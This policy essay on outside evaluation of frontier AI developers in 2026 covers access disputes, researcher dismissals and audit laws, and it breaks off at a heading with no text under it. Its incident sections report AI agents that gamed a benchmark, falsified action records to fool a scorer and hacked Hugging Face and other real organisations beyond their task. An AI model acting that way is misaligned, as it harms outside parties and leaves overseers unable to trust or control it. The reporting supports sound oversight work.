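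METR sorted the evidence into means (which harmful actions agents were capable of), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards). On this basis, it concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them hard to shut down. METR expected that limit to weaken substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

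Each company could have non-public details about itself removed or made anonymous, but none could veto the public report. All four saw a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response. The lack of a veto was an improvement over METR's review of Opus 4.6, published the same month, which Anthropic could have blocked.

METR made other concessions in exchange for this independence. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without the public knowing it had taken part, even if its reason was that the draft findings were too embarrassing. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the result, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. A reader therefore learns something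 about the industry but can't tell which of the four companies runs the greatest risk. Avoiding comparisons probably helped to get four competitors into one report, but it also removes much of the pressure on the worst of them to improve.

### Six days at OpenAI

Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had started the agents itself to test their hacking ability, so this wasn't quite the rogue deployment METR had described, but hundreds of them worked together for days on something nobody had authorised. At least a week passed before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

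OpenAI invited three outsiders, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they worked. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August, each time to address gaps they had pointed out in the data. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits.

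The first set of records covered about 285 agents, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the extra visits, the investigators had about 1,300 records with raw chains of thought, more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and the impressions of nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators estimate that this covered over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board.

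There was too much material for the investigators to read in full, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and checked samples themselves. Many records ran to several million tokens. Even one million tokens is very roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. At that length, 1,300 records would take one person more than 30 working years.

### What the agents were trying to do

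Each agent had a task from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents eventually joined in.

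Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the proof without doing the break-in. But they believed an automatic scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them, so they looked for information about the scorer. This search led about 700 of them to attack another company, Hugging Face. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check.

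The agents' reasoning shows that they knew the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours quickly took part. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the others. Many wanted to falsify the records of their actions so that the scorer would believe them, and about 7% of the records contained small falsified entries. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the scorer, not people.

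About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and most or all of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside testing tied to product launches would therefore not have covered the main model involved.

### What the investigators could not establish

Some questions stayed open because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave them out. The investigators covered 26 June to 13 July and concentrated on the last week. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's safeguards, or its plans to prevent a repeat. They could not say how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. These are arguably the most important questions about the incident, because the answers would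 show whether it is likely to happen again.

The investigators also could not rule out that agents had successfully altered some of the records, though they found no sign of this beyond the small falsified entries. They never learned why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July.

The AI agents that did the reading were a further weakness. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an act was plainly malicious. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote that their output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators admitted that they could not rule out that their assistants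 had lied to them, though they noticed no case of it. Relying on the agents was defensible, because the investigators had six days and 1,300 records and could otherwise have read almost nothing. But it leaves the individual stories less trustworthy than the broad findings, which rest on large counts and direct quotations.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the basic terms of the investigation. It allowed the investigators to quote 30 passages of raw reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100, and it removed some context about how it trained the research model. The investigators admitted that they had tried not to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an accident, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

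### What the public would not otherwise have known

The companies had already published a good deal before the outside report on Hugging Face appeared. OpenAI had described the secret message board at a security conference on 5 August. Its own 37-page report came out on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report and, unlike theirs, covered the period before and after the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This made OpenAI the fuller source on the sequence of events as a whole.

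The outside reviewers contributed most by explaining why the agents carried out the attack. Hugging Face's analysis had counted about 17,600 automated actions and explained them as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, The Decoder reported. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, so locking away the solutions would not have removed the motive. Only someone who could read the agents' reasoning could have corrected Hugging Face's explanation. OpenAI could have done so too, but because the agents were its own, it had an obvious interest in how people understood their motives.

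The November assessment disclosed information that no outsider could have measured. Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. According to Mowshowitz, including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so Anthropic's leaders may have learned much less from the assessment than outsiders did.

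The earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports added fewer new facts. They mainly produced two corrections, one to the account of the chain of thought and one to the survey, and an outsider's opinion of the reasoning. These are modest results for reviews that each took two or three months. But an internal Anthropic team also reviewed the 2025 report, and the wrong answer about training still reached METR.

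METR agreed with Anthropic in its reviews of October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026 that the risk of catastrophe was low, so none of these reviews shows how a company would respond to a finding that its model is too dangerous to use.

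## How access that depends on goodwill is refused, narrowed or suspended

No developer has yet had to choose between accepting an outside evaluator's verdict and using a model it badly wanted to use. But developers have turned evaluators away, rushed them and offered them less than promised for much smaller reasons, such as the inconvenience of a test or fear of a leak.

### Refusal and delay

The British government received its first refusal within weeks of the first promise of access. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis each agreed at Downing Street to let officials test their models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Sunak announced in June that the companies would give "early or priority access". The government and the companies had negotiated that wording but not what it meant in practice.

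The government then asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused. The companies had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft, and giving them to one government would have made it harder to refuse others. Officials dropped the request when they realized that the tests they had in mind could run through a chat interface. They privately admitted that asking had been a mistake, and chose to keep the companies friendly rather than press them and risk losing existing access.

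The government also worried that a company could watch the tests on its own servers and adjust its model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the institute's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves.

In spring 2024, Politico, citing four people close to the matter, reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without having given AISI access. Anthropic had also released models that March without letting the institute test them first. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Anthropic and AISI could work together to solve the practical problem Clark described, but Clegg's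 objection would have applied however good AISI became at testing.

The Politico report may have been too harsh. People at AISI, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, privately told a blogger who followed the dispute that the report was very wrong and that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing unreleased models. They could not say more because information about such models is secret. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a company has refused access or allowed a test that nobody can discuss.

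By January 2025, TIME had named three models that AISI tested before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI and Anthropic had therefore at most delayed access, and both were cooperating by the end of 2024. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that AISI received early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He did not list Meta, which leaves its position unclear but doesn't prove it had refused.

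It is hard to say whether any of these companies broke a promise. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* describes Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as having committed to give AISI pre-release access to their latest models. But they had never publicly agreed to a date or a minimum amount of access, so each could say it was still working out how to meet its commitment.

A similar dispute arose in August 2025, when 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking international safety commitments. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without publishing a full account of its safety tests alongside it. The company replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including AISI, had examined the model. That reply does not establish whether the testers had pre-deployment access, because they could have examined the model after its launch.

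### Less time to test

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its newest models from months to days, for both staff and outside testers. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. METR had only one week with GPT-4.5 two months earlier, which is consistent with the newspaper's report.

Automation works fairly well for existing tests, because software can run thousands of standard questions overnight, but much less well for anything new. If a model behaves strangely during testing, someone has to work out why, build a test for the behavior, and check whether the test measures what they think it does.

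Shortening a test is also easier to defend in public than refusing one. The developer can still name the evaluator in its system card, and few readers will ask how many days the evaluator had. Apollo had eight working days with Claude Opus 4.6 and declined to give a verdict, which is how readers know the time was too short. A less careful evaluator could have written a reassuring assessment in the same time.

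Developers can also choose to give more time to an evaluator who asks for it. The Hugging Face investigators got six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, and Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of the agents' records only on the last visit. If OpenAI had held them to two days, they would have had to draw conclusions from a small and selective part of the evidence.

### The September promises and the contracts

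On 12 September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and Altman promised them "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Within days, OpenAI also said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

Two people familiar with the negotiations that followed told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

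The companies were understandably worried about their trade secrets, but the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Details of how a developer rewarded a model during training would help a rival, but they might also show that the developer had accidentally taught the model to hide its reasoning. If the developer alone decides whether protecting the secret matters more than disclosing the evidence, it has a good deal of editorial control even if it never changes the conclusions.

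Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Reuters' sources were anonymous, and people on one side of a negotiation may have reasons to embarrass the other. But one of them also said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October, which someone who only wanted to make the company look bad would not volunteer.

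Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced a week later, came fairly close to Amodei's promise. Reuters reports that six METR employees got company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents and practices. Their access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

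The first two exclusions are easy to justify. The third could become a problem, because some designs might let a model do more of its reasoning in a form people can't read. An evaluator who can't study the design would have to infer this from the model's behavior.

The promise also applied more to METR than to anyone else. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in the lowest tier, where Anthropic must approve what it publishes, although it had already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after its next review.

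OpenAI's four agreements, announced on 16 November, were further from what its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Each assessor has a narrow task, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI also approves in advance many of the people they may speak to. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Mowshowitz adds that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an evaluator's main job. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

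Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI by then, had watched from inside the company as auditors negotiated for small improvements in access. Altman had already publicly promised what the auditors wanted, so Balesni asked his colleagues why the negotiations were happening at all and, by his account, got no good answer.

In its defence, OpenAI said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list and request formal statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

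The lack of standards explains why the four agreements differ and why some details are unsettled. It does not explain the departure from Altman's promise, because "employee-like" is already a standard, one that OpenAI could check against the access its own employees have. METR had also published a proposal in October that, as Mother Jones points out, asked for roughly the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have. Anthropic had shown a month earlier that a developer could agree to something close to it.

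OpenAI's better defence is that these are pilots. A company that has never given outsiders access to its training systems can reasonably start with a few weeks and one task, and Mowshowitz is glad that the work is happening at all. OpenAI and Transluce plan to start a longer assessment in early 2027, which should help show whether OpenAI will offer more than the November terms.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

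OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026, while it was still negotiating with assessors. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident. Both were lead authors on an influential paper about monitoring models' chains of thought. Wang had helped to popularise "pacing", the idea of slowing development of the most advanced systems so that safety research can catch up.

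OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), it described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had discussed in public. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company also said that each of the three had violated policies more than once, and that the misconduct was not limited to their work with an outside evaluator. It did not say publicly what any of them had done.

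The researchers gave these accounts:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done or when. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.
- Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. The researchers' letter, as quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
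- Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the letter also says that Wang told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, and that the three had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. If so, the company's leaders knew about at least some of the contacts.

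According to a later press account relayed in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, OpenAI was investigating a leak about a design feature of its Astra model that could make the model harder to monitor. Its security officers asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of their conversations on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, were set to delete themselves. That setting could hide a leak, but many people who care about security also use it for ordinary conversations. The researchers deny being the source of the leak.

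Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have good evidence that it can't publish without exposing private information or risking a lawsuit. Or the researchers may have done something that was normal until OpenAI changed its mind about what was acceptable. Both could be partly true if the researchers broke rules that OpenAI had rarely enforced.

The damage to outside evaluation doesn't depend much on the answer. Other employees know that three people who worked closely with outsiders lost their jobs, but they don't know which of those people's actions was the mistake, so the easiest way to be safe is to tell evaluators less. Wang later said she was worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really going on. METR also lost an experienced contact who knew the records and could explain them.

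The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said that it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, replies that the company would have said this whether it agreed or not, and that only something that required a sacrifice, such as visibly keeping and promoting outspoken staff, would convince anyone. Apollo's November agreement does contain a clear rule for employees whom OpenAI has not approved, but it requires Apollo to tell OpenAI before a substantive conversation with them, which is unlikely to reassure a nervous employee.

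Korbak and Balesni had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR, but OpenAI included METR among the four assessors it announced six weeks later. METR's assignment was smaller than it had proposed, though there is no evidence that the dismissals were the reason.

### When evaluators themselves fail

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended some outside testing because of security incidents, not embarrassing reports. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models, which were operating without their usual cyber safeguards, had reached the internet through a test environment that an outside company ran.

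Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its pre-release models and briefly paused its own. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), someone had misconfigured the external evaluation environment and left an internet connection open. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, so it may have doubted that the systems it found were real. Anthropic also blamed the models, which seem to have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

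AISI had a different kind of accident a few days before that disclosure. Between 25 and 28 July, it deliberately gave agents internet access in 122 cyber tests. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent used false identities to try to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

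These figures are of little use for estimating how often the models would misbehave for customers, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters. They are more informative about the risks of testing. If AISI had not given the agents internet access, it might never have learned that they would go this far, but that access exposed people who had not agreed to take part.

A pause was reasonable, and by 31 August Anthropic had restarted external testing under new conditions. Organisations that test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to isolating their tests from the internet by default and checking the isolation beforehand. They must also state what is off limits, confirm that the task is possible, and monitor the model so that a person can step in. Anthropic says it follows the same rules. Confirming that a task is possible matters because models that face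 an impossible task often look for another way to complete it, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face.

Anthropic shared the blame, admitting that it had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the set-up of the test environment, and that it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders, in its security drive that spring. Yet it alone decided when to stop the tests, when to restart them and on what conditions. During the pause, outsiders could not check its claims about the hacking ability of its unreleased models.

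The new conditions also give Anthropic some influence over how evaluators design their tests. An evaluator who wants to give a model internet access must now work out with the company whether they can reliably stop the model from going too far. Given what happened in July, it would be hard to argue for less caution. But a developer could use the same rule to block an awkward test, and a small research group may not be able to afford the monitoring.

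METR's security failures were failures to keep outsiders from using models. In March 2026, someone stole a key to public models from a researcher's poorly protected project and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its normal work uses enormous amounts of computation and because the developer had provided the credits free, so there was no large bill to alert it.

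In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff. When METR learned of the attack, it shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its own staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. Around the time of the attack, METR had also accidentally left some sensitive model output exposed to anyone who found a particular flaw. An independent security researcher found the flaw and told METR, which saw no sign that the hackers had used it.

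METR has since separated its public systems from its internal ones, hired a security lead, added monitoring and set up spending alerts. In its account, METR does not mention any developer withdrawing access, and OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards off for a report published that June. The developers may have trusted METR because it told the affected company quickly, or because nobody appeared to have stolen anything that mattered to them. They would probably find it much harder to overlook a theft of unreleased model output.

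### Whether dependence softens what evaluators publish

An evaluator that expects to need another invitation has a reason to soften its criticism. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for their privileged access. The developer doesn't have to threaten anyone, because the evaluator can imagine the next test going to someone less critical.

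Evaluators also have a reason to be blunt, since one that readers catch protecting a developer loses the reputation that made it worth inviting. But this pressure is weaker than the pressure to please the developer, who knows exactly what the evaluator found and will remember an unwelcome sentence, while readers will probably never learn what the evaluator left out.

Evaluators have published a fair amount of criticism despite this. METR publicly told Anthropic that a survey did not support Anthropic's safety claim. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) prominently reports its finding about possible rogue deployments inside four companies, which those companies would have been unlikely to publicise themselves. Apollo refused to give a verdict on Claude Opus 4.6. AISI reported unauthorised actions by both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, in tests that also made AISI look careless.

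This is good evidence that evaluators don't simply say what developers want, but much weaker evidence that they say everything they think. Suppose one evaluator finds three faults and publishes all three, while another finds five and publishes the three that will cause the least trouble. Readers see two equally critical reports. They could discover which evaluator withheld findings only by comparing the published version with the evaluator's notes or its private report to the developer.

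The known cases offer some hints that outside groups soften what they publish. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it. They said that, apart from the redactions, they removed nothing important to their conclusions, but admitted that they had not wanted to scare other developers away from inviting outsiders after an accident. METR also showed several AI companies its post about its own security failures before publishing it, and made minor changes to the wording in response.

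Neither example is scandalous, because a developer can correct real mistakes in a draft, and a company whose key was stolen has a fair interest in how METR describes the theft. The admission about the Hugging Face report counts in the investigators' favour, since an evaluator trying to hide its dependence would not have made it. But the admission also confirms that worry about future access affected what they wrote, and readers have only the investigators' word that the effect was small.

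METR's refusal to comment on the dismissals is harder to interpret. It declined even though OpenAI had just dismissed METR's main technical contact for the investigation and, by Korbak's account, had told him it was because of how he communicated with METR. METR may have been protecting its relationship with OpenAI, had confidential information it could not discuss, or not known enough to say anything useful.

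Disclosing limits on access tells readers only about the limits an evaluator can name. METR can say that a developer redacted a number, and Transluce can say that OpenAI denied a request, but neither disclosure covers requests an evaluator never made because it expected a refusal. AISI's predecessors stopped asking for weights in 2023 and concentrated on tests that did not need them. That was probably sensible, but even a completely frank report on those tests could leave out whatever only the weights would have revealed.

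## Laws, standards and agreements that could replace goodwill

Evaluators accepted narrow terms in 2026 partly because they would otherwise have had no access. A legal duty to give them access would strengthen their position, but laws described as requiring independent testing vary widely. Some let a government examine a model directly, while others require the developer to hire an auditor, who may never test the model.

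### Europe's power to test a model

The strongest power now in force is in Article 92 of the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents don't show whether the developer is complying with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, roughly a large-scale danger from the most capable models. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

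The Commission could therefore send in an evaluator that the developer would never have invited. But Article 92 gives the Commission a power to investigate, which it is not obliged to use on every new model.

The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they meet the Act's duties, provides for routine outside testing. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. They can also skip it if they searched early and found nobody qualified, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

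The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could abuse it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. The Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days, which would at least leave evidence of how hard the developer had looked for an evaluator. Signing the Code is also optional, and Meta declined in 2025, so it must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

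### Illinois and California

Illinois enacted SB 315 in the summer of 2026. From 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, explains that the auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other apart from the fee, which can't depend on the result.

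The auditor can recommend improvements, but it mainly checks whether the developer did what it said it would. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit of compliance with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they handle catastrophic risks. If a framework promises to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, the developer could pass the audit by running a weak test on each one.

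In July 2026, neither California nor New York required such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Two California bills dealt with auditors. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection from lawsuits. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither version gave evaluators a right to enter a company without its consent, but both could have helped to organise the profession that such a right would need.

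### Washington's voluntary arrangements

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release. A draft had allowed 90 days, but the signed order cut this to 30 after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final version, Fortune (2026) reported. If developers offer the full 30 days, evaluators would still have more time than the week or two they have often had.

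Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promises to control and monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the process.

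Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. A signatory could therefore hire a friendly evaluator for a week and still claim to have kept its promise. The Accord does acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Lawmakers could cite that line if a signatory objects to compulsory audits.

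### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July. It would require two kinds of outside review. Large developers, with at least $1 billion of AI spending and more than $50 million of revenue over three years, would need an annual audit of whether they comply with their own frameworks, as in Illinois. Very large developers, with at least $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue, would also need review by an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Department of Commerce.

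The verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, which Illinois does not require of its auditors. It could demand unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not edit the government's copy first. The public version could contain redactions but would have to explain them, and officials could ask Commerce to review any that seemed excessive. The verifier would also have to disclose any material limit on its access. Evaluators had to negotiate with OpenAI for the right to disclose such limits.

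Refusing access could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day, and a court could order it to comply. At the maximum rate, a violation lasting a year would cost $365 million, which is about 0.7% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue and less than a quarter of the EU's maximum fine. The court order may therefore be the stronger threat.

If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. For less urgent faults, the developer would have to explain what it intended to do, and the verifier would say whether that was enough. But the bill mostly leaves the question of when a fix becomes compulsory to later regulations. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that championed this system of licensed verifiers, wants the government to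 be able to push companies to fix such faults earlier.

The bill's future is uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action since the bill was referred to House committees on the day it was introduced. The July version would also have stopped states from imposing new audit duties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among that version's targets, so Congress could have ended the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

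Democrats won both houses in November. Trahan then released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the new version would also add audit requirements for AI that helps build its successors, but that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Any version that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

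Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 outline for governing frontier AI would require independent audits before release and make developers give qualified testers the access they need, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

### Who would have to grant what

| Status | Instrument | Who grants access, and to whom | To what | When | If the developer refuses |
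|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | EU AI Act, Article 92 | Developers of general-purpose models, to the Commission or experts it appoints | The model, including source code | When the Commission investigates, since August 2026 | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| In force, optional to sign | EU Code of Practice | Signatories, to qualified evaluators they choose | Models with systemic risk | Before release, with two exceptions | It must show another way that it complies with the Act |
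| In place, voluntary | US order of June 2026 | Developers that opt in, to the federal government | Advanced models | Up to 30 days before release | Nothing |
| Signed, voluntary | White House Accord | Six companies, to an auditor or evaluator they choose | Controls, monitoring and detection systems | No date | Nothing |
| Signed, audits not yet due | Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, to an auditor they hire | All reasonably necessary materials | Every year from 2028 | The attorney general can seek civil penalties |
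| Pending, under revision | FRONTIER Act, audit | Large developers, to an auditor they hire | Records, staff and systems | Every year, starting a year after enactment | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Pending, under revision | FRONTIER Act, verification | Very large developers, to a licensed verifier they hire | Records, staff and systems, including for internal use | Continuously, starting within a year of the first suitable licence | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
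| Proposed in outline | Cantwell's framework | Developers of covered models, to qualified testers and auditors | What they need to assess risks and incidents | Before release and continuously | Not specified in the outline |
| Introduced in 2025 | California SB 813, 2025 version | Developers seeking certification, to a designated private body | What the body's rules require | When they seek certification | No certificate |
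| Introduced in 2025 | California AB 1405, 2025 version | Nobody; auditors enrol with the state | Nothing | Before an audit that state law requires | Not applicable |

The FRONTIER Act rows give the July text, because Trahan had published only an outline of the revision.

### Britain's unfinished debate

The British government said in 2024 that it would establish its testing institute, AISI, by an act of Parliament. That November, the science minister, Patrick Vallance, told lawmakers that the testing itself might stay voluntary (Hersey, 2024, *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says*). The two positions are compatible, because an act could protect AISI from closure by a future minister without obliging OpenAI to send it anything.

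By August 2026, testing was still voluntary. Narayan, the AI minister, had defended the system in evidence to Parliament in July but said that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. In his favour, three leading developers were already cooperating. eWeek notes that a law would have to define whether a test covers only the model or also an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. AISI's own accidents that month had shown how much this distinction matters.

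The case for waiting to legislate looked weaker in September, when the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI. A British legal duty to give AISI access would have given the companies a legal reason to resist. It might also have led them to launch later in Britain, because British law has much less power over a model that isn't sold there. Legislation would probably help AISI more when a company is reluctant to give access than when the US government objects.

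### The argument for compulsion

Under voluntary access, the developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse. A legal duty removes that choice and makes breaking a promise of access an offence. When OpenAI's agreements fell short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised, the assessors could accept less or walk away. A verifier with a legal right of access to records and staff could ask a court, or at least the government, to enforce that right. It would also have less need to soften its reports in order to be invited back.

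Most of the instruments in the table, including Illinois, the FRONTIER Act, the EU Code and the Accord, let the developer choose who examines it, although supporters often say the developer would lose that choice. A developer can therefore look for the least demanding firm that qualifies, which gives firms that want to keep the contract a reason to be lenient. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, said his colleagues were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The obvious remedy is for a regulator to assign the evaluator and pay it from fees charged to all developers, but neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act does so.

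### Four objections

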